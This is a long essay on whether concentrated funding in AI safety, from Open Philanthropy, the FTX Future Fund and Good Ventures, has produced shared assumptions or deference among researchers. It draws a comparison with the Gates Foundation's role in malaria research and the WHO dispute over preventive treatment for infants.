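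Conflict-of-interest rules help readers account for personal and financial ties. METR asks its staff to write down any potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment much less. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses Karnofsky's marriage and his financial interest, through his wife, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky gave the marriage as one reason to clear up any confusion about his role in Open Philanthropy's grants. When a commenter suggested that he stood to lose a fortune if AI development paused, he replied that his wife had no plan to sell all her shares, that the conflict would remain even if she did, and that he would pause AI development if it were up to him. Readers can take these disclosures into account, but they have no comparable way to discount for a shared assumption. Two evaluators who own no shares and have never worked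 for a lab may still have learned the same mistake from the same mentor.

The charge that commercial interests created the worry about AI is weaker. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Most respondents had presumably never worked for Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, so shared staff can't be the main reason for their concern. Their answers support the general claim that the danger is serious, but not the February 2026 meeting's 25% median or short timelines.

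Alexander also points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to raise share prices, but it doesn't show that they reached the view independently, because several of them knew one another by the mid-2010s. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the next year.

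People who move between these organizations often criticise their employers. Carlsmith wrote that he was much more worried about misalignment than most people at Anthropic and might have pushed harder for regulation. He also took seriously the objection that having so many safety researchers at one company might lead them to think alike or hesitate to criticise it, but he decided to join anyway. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic publicly agreed with a researcher who had just resigned in protest.

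These disagreements are strong evidence that being paid by a company doesn't stop people from criticizing it. They are weaker evidence of independent thinking about AI risk, because nearly all of them make the same criticism. Carlsmith, Christiano and the researcher who resigned all think their companies are too relaxed about a danger that their wider circle already takes very seriously. The views of someone who had worked at Open Philanthropy, METR and Anthropic and become less worried would be more informative, but such a person has less reason to stay in the field and may never publicly explain what changed their mind.

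## The Gates Foundation and malaria research

Malaria researchers have also argued about a dominant funder, and trials later showed whether the work it favoured was sound. In February 2008 the New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme of the World Health Organization (WHO). Kochi warned that many of the world's leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" and that their research funding was linked, which gave each of them a reason to protect the others' work. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, an article on cancer screening in Vietnam, quotes parts of the memo. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi also feared that the Gates Foundation's dominance would lower the quality of peer review and leave WHO with no role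 in policymaking. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports that the memo went to the heads of health agencies with a request for similar stories, and that the foundation rejected the argument.

### The foundation's share of the money

The foundation had made malaria research a much bigger field. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) puts its spending at about $1.2 billion since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year, compared with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s. G-FINDER, a survey of spending on neglected diseases, gives the largest funders' shares of malaria research from 2007, and Wanyoike (2025), in *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally*, gives them for 2024:

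| Funder | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 27% | 32% | 31% | 24% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 18% | 19% | 20% | 27% |
| All drug and biotechnology companies | 19% | 17% | 17% | 25% |

The foundation's one-third share in 2008 may understate its ability to run a cartel, because the total includes money from governments and companies. In 2009 the foundation supplied 86% of philanthropic funding for malaria research, more than Coefficient Giving's 73% of the listed AI safety funding in 2025. If labs and governments are counted too, Coefficient Giving's share may be nearer a third, much like the foundation's in 2008. The foundation also supplied about two thirds of the growth in malaria research funding between 2007 and 2008, so scientists looking for new money would have depended on it more than its overall share suggests.

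The survey itself depends on funders it describes. Its publisher, Impact Global Health (2025), thanks the Gates Foundation for funding the project and Open Philanthropy for core funding. This shows how hard it can be to study a dominant funder without its money, but it is no reason to doubt the figures.

### The treatment and the trials

The memo came during a dispute over intermittent preventive treatment in infants. Health workers give babies a full course of an antimalarial drug at set ages, usually at routine vaccination visits, whether or not they are infected. The drug was sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, which cost 13 to 23 cents a dose, according to Clínic Barcelona's *Malaria control method could prevent 6 million new infant cases*.

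The first trial, published in 2001, compared 350 treated infants in Ifakara, Tanzania, with 351 who received a placebo. The treated infants had 59% fewer bouts of malaria. There were few other ways to prevent the disease at the time, and the result caused great excitement. In 2003 researchers formed a consortium with staff from WHO and the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF. The Gates Foundation funded the consortium and was also a member.

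The consortium hoped to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005. It set up a unit inside WHO to prepare the evidence for WHO's own reviewers. For *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (2018), D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed 29 people involved in this and a related decision. One recalled that the consortium's schedule had a "green line", a day when it would present all its evidence. Members took green to mean go and assumed the results would support the treatment.

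The later results were less impressive. Cruz and Walt, in *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy*, list the trials and who mainly paid for them. These six went into a pooled analysis:

| Trial | Main funders | Reduction in malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Ifakara, Tanzania | WHO | 59% |
| Tamale, Ghana | German government, Charité hospital | 32% |
| Navrongo, Ghana | British government | 30% |
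| Lambaréné, Gabon | Consortium, German government | 23% |
| Manhiça, Mozambique | Consortium, BBVA Foundation | 21% |
| Kumasi, Ghana | German government | 21% |

In the pooled analysis of 7,930 infants, those treated had 30% fewer bouts of malaria than those given a placebo, about half the effect in the first trial. They also had 38% fewer hospital admissions with malaria. There were 56 deaths in the treated group and 53 in the placebo group, too few to tell whether the treatment saved lives.

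The trials the foundation paid for found smaller reductions than the rest, whereas bias from its money should have made them look better. The two trials with consortium money found an average reduction of 22%, compared with 36% in the other four, or 28% if Ifakara is excluded. Two later trials that only the consortium funded found a reduction of about 26% in Kenya and no protection in northern Tanzania. Six or eight trials in different places can't rule out a small bias, but nothing here resembles the heart-drug case, in which companies favoured researchers whose methods gave the answer the companies wanted.

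The article on cancer screening makes that kind of accusation. It says that studies by a research alliance compared Pap tests analysed in developing countries' laboratories with a rival test analysed in American or European ones. It suggests that this was an unintended result of how the foundation chooses its projects. If the tests were compared in this way, the study design itself favoured the rival test. The malaria trials were harder to bias in this way because they compared infants given the drug with infants given a placebo at the same site.

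### Why WHO hesitated

WHO's expert group first recommended the treatment in October 2006, for places where the drug still worked and on condition that countries monitored the results. In early 2007, final results from Kumasi and Tamale showed some rebound in anaemia and possible cases of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. WHO cancelled the last stage of its review and called the experts back. In October 2007 they declined to recommend general use. They were unsure how well the treatment prevented anaemia and severe malaria, whether it worked against highly resistant parasites, and what dose and timing were best.

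The safety worry was reasonable even though the trials were large. About 4,000 infants in the pooled trials received the treatment. If it caused a severe reaction in one infant in 10,000, there was a 67% chance that none of those 4,000 would have one. But a programme that treated ten million infants would cause about a thousand severe reactions.

There were also practical doubts about the treatment. Many districts couldn't measure drug resistance, and where malaria is seasonal, a vaccination visit may come months before the infections. Some researchers thought the treatment might only delay malaria. Brieger (2008), in *IPTi still in limbo, doubts remain*, cites a review of the evidence that raised the possibility of long-term harm.

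Many in the consortium thought WHO was stalling. Some told Cruz and Walt that the reviewers were the wrong people and that Kochi, the malaria programme's director, who was believed to dislike the treatment, had too much influence over them. So each side accused the other of letting a powerful figure distort the review.

The foundation had already sought another opinion in mid-2007, when it commissioned a review from the Institute of Medicine, an American body that advises on health policy. The institute's committee heard from both the consortium and WHO's malaria programme. The institute's *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* (July 2008) called the treatment promising for infants at high risk and worthy of continued investment, but warned of problems with drug supply, resistance and public acceptance.

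This review was more independent than a review by the consortium itself, but the foundation had chosen to commission it. The Institute of Medicine's *Appendix A Committee Members and Staff* lists 13 members, from institutions including American universities, the University of Ibadan, the US National Institutes of Health and an American military research institute. One worked at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which had carried out the initial trials, according to its *Intermittent preventive treatment for malaria control*. Some of D'Souza and Parkhurst's interviewees found the review irritating or thought it undermined WHO, and interviewees suggested that it had no effect on WHO's decision.

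WHO's experts recommended the treatment in April 2009, after seeing more data on skin reactions and results from pilot programmes in several countries. By then the malaria programme had only an acting director, who had agreed to the meeting. It's hard to know how much of the change in verdict was due to the new evidence and how much to the change of leadership.

WHO made the recommendation formal policy in 2010, for areas with moderate to high transmission where resistance to the drug was not too common. In 2022, long after Kochi and the original consortium had left the argument, WHO widened the treatment's use by relaxing the rules on age and number of doses, and renamed it perennial malaria chemoprevention.

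### What Kochi got right

Several researchers shared Kochi's concern about independence. Some told Cruz and Walt that their institutions held other grants from the foundation, which they saw as a possible conflict of interest. Others worried that junior scientists would be afraid to question the results. One wondered whether a "party line" had formed, and another said that "once you champion something you cease to see other people's points of view". Interviewees from developing countries often sympathized with WHO's caution.

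Other researchers welcomed the foundation's involvement as well as its money. Consortium members largely found its hands-on approach helpful, especially in 2008, when they thought WHO's process had stopped. One said that scientists who have shown that something works can't avoid advocating it, but that someone independent should review the evidence. Some saw the dispute as a clash between a foundation that wanted to move quickly and an organization that answers to its member countries, rather than a scandal.

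The main histories of the dispute come largely from inside the same network. Cruz, Walt and D'Souza all worked at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, though Parkhurst was at the London School of Economics, and the consortium paid for Cruz and Walt's study. These ties evidently didn't prevent criticism of the foundation, since both papers report plenty of it.

Kochi seems to have been right that agreement among the foundation's grantees deserved less weight than their number suggested. That was a reason to examine the trials themselves, and their results stood up to scrutiny. Governments and WHO had paid for most of them. The treatment worked in most places, though less well than its enthusiasts had claimed. If WHO had approved it on their original schedule, countries would have expected far more protection than they got and would not have known about the possible skin reactions.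 But two and a half years passed between WHO's first recommendation and its last, and infants who might have benefited went untreated. Cruz and Walt report that an evaluation in five districts of southern Tanzania found no effect on child survival, so it is uncertain how much harm the delay did.

The history of a related treatment suggests that shared funding doesn't have to cause such a fight. The foundation also funded studies of monthly preventive drugs for children under five in West African areas where malaria is highly seasonal. The first trial found 86% protection, and later trials found 75% on average. The researchers met WHO informally and did not campaign for a decision by a set date. WHO's experts approved the treatment unanimously at a single meeting in 2011. Stronger and more consistent results made the decision easier, but D'Souza and Parkhurst found that people also trusted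 these researchers more because the researchers did not behave like advocates. WHO had meanwhile replaced its layers of malaria committees with a simpler and more open system, partly because of the earlier dispute.

### The call for eradication

The foundation had a larger effect on questions that no trial could settle. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. Hardly any experts expected this within the next few decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), and Kochi thought the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets.

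The eradication goal changed what scientists worked on. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes a new emphasis on vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. A person who received one could still catch malaria but could not pass it on. Researchers also looked for a pill that would cure the disease and block its spread. Such products make most sense if the aim is to eradicate malaria. If eradication is out of reach, a vaccine that protects the person who receives it may be a better use of the money.

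Spending on new products to control mosquitoes more than doubled between 2008 and 2009, and the foundation supplied nearly 90% of the increase. Spending on vaccines also rose, but largely because one candidate, RTS,S, had reached expensive late-stage trials, so not every change in these years followed from the new goal.

A trial can show whether a vaccine blocks transmission, but not whether eradication was the right aim for the field. The Gates Foundation's *Malaria* still called eradication a top priority in November 2026, and anyone who thought in 2007 that it was decades away has not yet been proved wrong.

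### How AI strategy compares

The largest questions in AI strategy are more like eradication than like the infant treatment. WHO and the consortium disagreed about the drug, but both accepted that a placebo-controlled trial was the way to test it. Researchers can run experiments on narrower questions about AI, such as whether a particular kind of training stops a model from deceiving its users, but nobody can run a controlled trial of a pause in AI development. Even the narrower experiments, like the malaria trials, can easily miss a rare but disastrous failure in a few thousand tests.

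Malaria research also had an outside body, WHO, whose approval mattered. In 2007 WHO refused to approve the treatment, although a major funder wanted a different answer. AI strategy has nothing quite like this. Government institutes test models, but they don't rule on whether the field's forecasts or proposed remedies are sound. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the evidence, comes closest, but it does not recommend policies. When Open Philanthropy wanted outside experts to examine Carlsmith's argument, it chose the reviewers itself. That was better than no review, but unlike WHO's experts, those reviewers could not stop anything from going ahead.

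An AI panel with that kind of authority would need members from outside the field's main network, but it should be possible to find them among academic AI researchers. The malaria case suggests keeping advocates off the panel as well. One participant in the dispute told D'Souza and Parkhurst that WHO should never have had a staff member in the consortium, because WHO would later have to judge the consortium's evidence. The same objection would apply to a panel member who had helped a lab design the safety policy under review.

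Errors also show up much faster in malaria research. Infants fall ill within months, and the first trial's figure of 59% had fallen to 30% within eight years. Some AI forecasts can be checked about as quickly. Six years were enough to show that Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. But estimates of the chance of catastrophe can't be checked in this way. Suppose one group gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, another gives 5%, and an outsider thinks each equally likely to be right. A century without a catastrophe would favour the second group by only 0.95 to 0.75, so the outsider should then be 56% confident in that group. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against it, but would come too late for the evidence to be used.

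When WHO had doubts, it could ask for another year of data, and the delay would do real but limited harm. People who expect human-level AI within a few years think they may not have time to wait for better evidence. If they are right, they will have to act on weaker evidence than WHO required, and the independence of the people assessing that evidence will matter more.

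## Two funding shocks, FTX in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024

Nobody could deliberately withdraw a major funder's money to see what researchers would say without it, but something close to that has happened twice in AI strategy. The FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become one of the field's largest funders, collapsed in November 2022. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, stopped funding several smaller areas.

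A sudden loss of funding can help show whether grants were paying for work or for agreement. If researchers stop working on a question but keep their opinions about it, the money was paying for work. If their opinions change too, the money may have been paying for agreement, although people who leave a subject may also change their minds because they no longer hear the arguments for it. The test works best when the loss is unrelated to the opinions. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed because of fraud, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Good Ventures chose what to stop funding, so its exits are harder to interpret.

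### A second large funder

The Future Fund launched in late February 2022 with money from FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried ran. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that it had made 262 grants and investments by the end of June, worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million by the start of August. At that rate, it would have given roughly $75 million a year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave in 2023.

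The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. They recommended grants, and staff usually decided within 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. Of the fund's 76 AI grants, 60 came from regrantors and 15 from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications on all subjects. Staff found the remaining one themselves.

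The fund hoped that regrantors would cover for the blind spots of a small staff choosing everything. But it estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects it would probably have been happy to fund anyway. So only about $6 million of the $31 million that regrantors had given away by June went to projects the staff might not have thought worth funding. The staff would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects, so the scheme did more to find new projects than to bring in different judgments about which ones deserved money. This is to be expected, because the fund looked for regrantors who shared its values and paid them partly according to whether it later funded the same projects itself.

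### Paying to be proved wrong

In September 2022 the fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed three ways in which they might be mistaken: AI might be "a misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more attention, or they might be working on the wrong aspects of it. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true. They published three probabilities and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved any of them far enough:

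| Claim | The fund's estimate | Prize for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it will kill humanity or drastically curtail its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

An entry that moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75% would have earned $1.5 million. The fund recognised that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. So it planned a separate panel of superforecasters, who could award smaller prizes to entries that the fund had wrongly passed over.

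Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, made the estimates and explained that he was "heavily citing" Open Philanthropy's reports. For the danger of AI, he relied on Carlsmith, though he thought Carlsmith's final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. Dividing Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% by his 65% chance that such systems arrive by 2070 gives a little over 15%, almost exactly the fund's figure. Beckstead's timelines were more cautious than those in Cotra's 2020 report, which implies a chance of roughly a third by 2043, so he had not simply copied Open Philanthropy's numbers.

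Still, the second large funder's judgment was not fully independent of the first's. If the two funders counted equally and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would have been equivalent to 1.25 independent funders by the formula for the effective number of voices. FTX's collapse would then have cost the field a great deal of money but only reduced the effective number of funders from 1.25 to 1.

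### The collapse

The contest had been open for seven weeks when FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before in an open letter, which apologised for the "many committed grants" they expected they could not honour (Fortune, 2022). Beckstead later wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and encouraged entrants to save their work for the contest Open Philanthropy planned for 2023. People who wanted to challenge the Future Fund's views therefore had to take their arguments to Open Philanthropy, whose reports had helped form those views.

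Some grantees never received money they had been promised. Others faced clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's creditors recover payments it made shortly before it failed. McAleese reports that grantees had to return many donations made after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy. A grantee who had spent such a grant on rent or salaries could be worse off than one who had never received it.

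Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* appeared five days after FTX's bankruptcy. It invited people working on AI, biosecurity or effective altruism to apply if their FTX funding had never arrived, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and recorded its help for organizations separately. The EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* also lists an emergency fund from Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, and a peer support network.

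Open Philanthropy could not simply take over the Future Fund's commitments. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it said that its available capital had fallen over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and that it would have to raise its funding standards now that more projects needed its money. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it worked out how much to raise those standards. According to Longterm Wiki, it later ended the pause and set a new standard.

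Commenters disagreed about how many orphaned projects to save. One argued that the people and ideas were as good as before and only the money had shrunk, so each remaining dollar should do more good than usual. They suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were keenest on and starting with those. Another replied that having received FTX money didn't make a project worth keeping, and preferred three-month grants to help people move on. The underlying disagreement was about how much weight to give the Future Fund's approval as a second opinion. Because its staff relied so heavily on Open Philanthropy's research, its approval of AI projects deserved less weight than the fund's size suggested, though its staff may have learned things about particular grantees that Open Philanthropy didn't know.

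Other donors covered part of the loss. Five new grantmakers started in 2023, and by that autumn four of them had together committed less than $10 million. Some of that money came from Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund also expected to raise its giving from about $18 million in 2022 to at least $30 million in 2023.

### Whether people changed their minds

The loss of money did not make people less interested in the field. Bergal (2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund averaged 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, even though it had raised its standards at the end of 2022. In July 2023 an alignment researcher wrote that grantmakers had once complained of too few good projects but now mostly complained of too little money. Open Philanthropy kept the same focus areas and still expected to spend billions on them.

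The rise in applications after FTX's bankruptcy is enough to reject the crudest version of the charge, that people worried about AI only because FTX was paying them to. But the rise has other possible causes. Some applicants had presumably lost FTX grants and needed to replace them. ChatGPT also came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. It drew far more people to the subject and gave them a better reason to become more worried about AI that winter than any change in philanthropy did.

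A more basic problem is that the largest surviving funder held much the same views. Suppose the Future Fund had supported 100 people, 20 of whom exaggerated their worry about AI. If 70 of the 100 then applied to Open Philanthropy or similar funders, those 70 had the same reason as before to sound worried. Only the other 30 were free to say what they thought. About six of them would have been exaggerating, so a survey of all 100 would have found a change of about six percentage points. A survey limited to the 70 applicants would have found no change, because 20% of them would still have been exaggerating.

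So FTX's collapse tested dependence on FTX, but it was a poor test of dependence on funders who worry about AI. It affected people emotionally as well as financially. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, describes "rage" and "self-hatred" after the crash. Someone who left the field that winter might have done so because they lost a grant or because they lost faith in the people who had vouched for Bankman-Fried.

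The Future Fund came close to running a proper experiment. Besides the regrantors, it recruited over 50 people who could recommend grants but had no budget, and it randomly assigned some people to one programme or the other. It had planned to review the scheme after September 2022. If the list of those random assignments still exists, someone could ask both groups whether their opinions about AI changed that year. With 100 people in one group and 50 in the other, a difference of about 17 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance, and smaller groups would make the test weaker. The survey would test whether controlling money changes people's beliefs, rather than whether receiving it does, but it would have a comparison group.

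### Good Ventures pulls back

The 2024 cuts were much smaller. Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that by default it would not enter new ones. If it was giving around $700 million a year, as Open Philanthropy had planned for 2023, the cuts came to less than $35 million. Good Ventures said that its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", that each area it funded took its leaders' time and energy, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

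Neither organization published a list of the areas losing funding. A commenter pieced one together: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, some work on gene editing, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally). Oliver Habryka added that his organization, Lightcone, and other parts of the rationalist community around LessWrong had also lost support. He thought the policy worked more like a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions than a narrowing of priorities.

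Dustin Moskovitz spent hours answering critics in the discussion that followed. He has since deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. Longterm Wiki points out that not every anonymous comment there is his, but the context usually shows which ones are.

He gave reasons beyond protecting his reputation, which is the usual explanation. He did worry that work on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. But he objected when people reduced everything to public relations, and said that "energy, attention, stress, political influence" were scarcer than capital. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported a controversial San Francisco prosecutor. People in the city blamed him for backing the prosecutor, though he hadn't voted for him. He had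 also disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default. By the end he said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it did more good than harm.

A donor can reasonably stop funding something for these reasons, but they give other people little reason to conclude that the subject doesn't matter. Some people nevertheless seem to have drawn such conclusions from Open Philanthropy's budget. One commenter had met several people who took its priorities as considered verdicts and assumed that they would divide their own time or money the same way. These people were deferring partly to research and partly to two donors' tolerance for stress, and they couldn't tell which was which. Moskovitz made this harder by choosing not to explain individual decisions, because he found that each explanation gave critics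 something new to attack.

The clearest case of donors changing what people did without changing their opinions was inside Open Philanthropy, where grants stopped in areas that staff still thought worth funding. Berger wrote that staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures would not pay for it. He confirmed that the donors had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on this decision. Habryka predicted that staff, if asked, would say they could no longer make a good part of their most valuable grants. Someone, apparently Berger, accepted in reply that the loss was "non-trivial" but was less sure that it was huge.

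### Moskovitz and Habryka

Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had helped create the dependence it now regretted. He had spent years on projects that would let more donors take part, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme. Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and, he said, had several times discouraged him from doing it. By his account, he asked for money to develop and run Lightspeed, waited six months, and then heard that Open Philanthropy would fund only LessWrong. He said no one had asked what the rest would cost.

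Another commenter thought Open Philanthropy's refusal made sense because Tallinn was already paying for these programmes, and money from Open Philanthropy would only have made the programmes less independent of it. Habryka answered that he had wanted Open Philanthropy's help in building something other donors could use, not its money to give away. He conceded that it was not crazy to think Tallinn better placed to pay, but said that remarks by Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them had the larger effect. Nobody from Open Philanthropy gave its side in detail, so Habryka's is the only full account.

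Moskovitz did not dispute it. He was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. He said that when FTX appeared, he felt the field was finally getting more funders, and that after it collapsed he became fixated on the subject again. He also wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", that he had not intended it, and that he would try to reduce it. This is a striking admission from a main donor, but a secondhand one, since he doesn't work in Open Philanthropy's office and said he was trusting Habryka's reading of how people felt, apparently meaning the staff there.

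The two men largely agreed on the remedy. Moskovitz offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or enlarge it, and said his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control. Habryka doubted that a new donor who gave through Open Philanthropy could be independent of Moskovitz, because staff would still worry about how their grants reflected on Good Ventures. He thought anyone bringing more than about $200 million should set up a separate organization with some of the same staff. Another participant considered this too pessimistic, since many think tanks have started with one funder and later built a reputation of their own.

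Having more independent funders may also mean less careful public relations. One commenter pointed out that a dominant funder can refuse to support projects that would embarrass the whole movement, and that FTX's rapid spending had paid for several that did.

The wider community was partly to blame. One participant regretted having advised people before 2022 against taking well-paid jobs to fund donations, when two very large funders seemed to make small donors unnecessary. If many people followed such advice, the field had fewer other donors to turn to when one of those funders failed and the other became more selective.

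Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes a major shift towards working with other funders. Habryka has meanwhile built the sort of platform he had wanted. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a system in which donors see the same applications, choose which evaluators to trust, and split the cost of projects that several of them like. No donor can veto another's grant. For the first round, Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million, with more to follow if it goes well. Moskovitz would then provide about a fifth of the round's money, far less than his share of the field's funding.

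It is good evidence that the two men meant what they said in 2024. Whether it adds independent judgment depends on the evaluators. Of the seven confirmed for the first round, two lead or helped found MIRI, one runs two of the participating funds, and one is Habryka. These evaluators will probably disagree with Coefficient Giving's staff more than another set of its advisers would, but nearly all of them have belonged to the same circles for years.

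### Digital minds after the cut

Digital minds research gives some idea of what happens to a small subject when the main donor leaves. Good Ventures had mostly declined to enter the area, so it had no large programme to close, but someone at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated that its withdrawal had cost the organization significant funding for work on digital sentience. Rethink Priorities had raised some money elsewhere but had no long-term funding commitments. Its insect welfare work did better because another donor, the Navigation Fund, promised to sustain it through 2026.

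On 1 October 2025, less than a year and a half after the announcement, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to supporting digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects and some research on very broad questions about the future. He gave no new argument about whether AI systems might matter morally. He said that with other donors now involved, he didn't think any of this was a huge change.

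By the summer of 2026, Longview Philanthropy had a separate Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, listed the welfare of AI systems among its main interests in AI. The funding gap has closed at least in part, but perhaps not completely, since it is unclear how much of this money reaches digital minds research. It is also unclear whether either funder entered the area because Good Ventures had left, or would have entered it anyway as AI systems became more capable.

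Despite the new money, people still disagree about what the field should study. In a discussion of *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, one commenter worried that broad recruitment would attract people interested in whether today's AI systems are conscious. The commenter cared far more about what kinds of minds might eventually fill the universe, and thought recruiting people to work on the first question was worth almost nothing. If a few funders decide which of these questions to fund jobs on, people who join later may mistake the funders' choice for a research finding.

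Several people defended digital minds research in 2024 directly to the donor who had just declined to fund it, and others replied that it could wait until after human-level AI. Neither side seems to have based its view on funding. But people who publicly disagree with a major donor are not typical, and a researcher who quietly moved to a better-funded subject and came to think it more important would not have shown up in the discussion. To find such people, someone would have had to survey researchers' views in early 2024 and again a year later, and compare those who lost funding with those in areas that Good Ventures kept funding.

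## What followed when central figures changed their views

Without a survey of that kind, the best evidence of deference may be how others respond when a leading thinker changes their mind. If they soon adopt the new view and cite the leader's opinion as their reason, they are probably deferring. If people outside the leader's circle change their views at about the same time and cite the same evidence, that evidence probably persuaded them all. If nobody follows, the leader was less central than people thought.

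When others quickly follow a leader's change of view, the timing is weak evidence of deference if there is a lot of AI news, as there has been in most months since ChatGPT came out. Suppose someone who defers to the leader has a 60% chance of announcing the same change within a month. Someone who judges independently might have a 5% chance in a quiet month, but a 40% chance in a month when a striking new model comes out. Seeing someone follow within a month would then multiply the odds that they are deferring by 12 in the quiet month, but by only 1.5 in the busy one.

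Publication dates can also mislead readers about who changed their views first. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as something like senior advisers on AI. By this account, the speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. A listener who later published a short timeline would have seemed to reach that view before people close to Open Philanthropy, even though the listener had heard it from them.

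### Karnofsky and the missing experts

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He thought the institute had wrongly assumed that advanced AI would be an agent pursuing goals rather than a tool that people use. He also gave a lot of weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed its arguments. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he explains that he took this silence as a sign that experts had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them.

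Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete objections. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the AI researchers Karnofsky read made the argument about tools that he had made. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him, and in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) he announced that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year.

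If AI researchers would have ignored MIRI whether it was right or wrong, their silence was no evidence either way. Karnofsky was right to stop counting it as evidence, but this only removed an objection. His more direct reasons came from advances in machine learning, which made agents look easier to build than tools and made it seem harder to see how AI systems reach their decisions.

Bostrom, Russell and Musk had all taken public positions before Karnofsky did, and he even worried that the subject now had so much attention that it no longer needed Open Philanthropy's money. Shared evidence explains his change of mind fairly well, although much of that evidence was other people's reaction to one book. The effects of his change depended more on his authority. Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give a few individuals, including him, major weight in its choices. Grants followed his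 change of mind, and applicants who had never read his reasons had a new incentive to work on AI.

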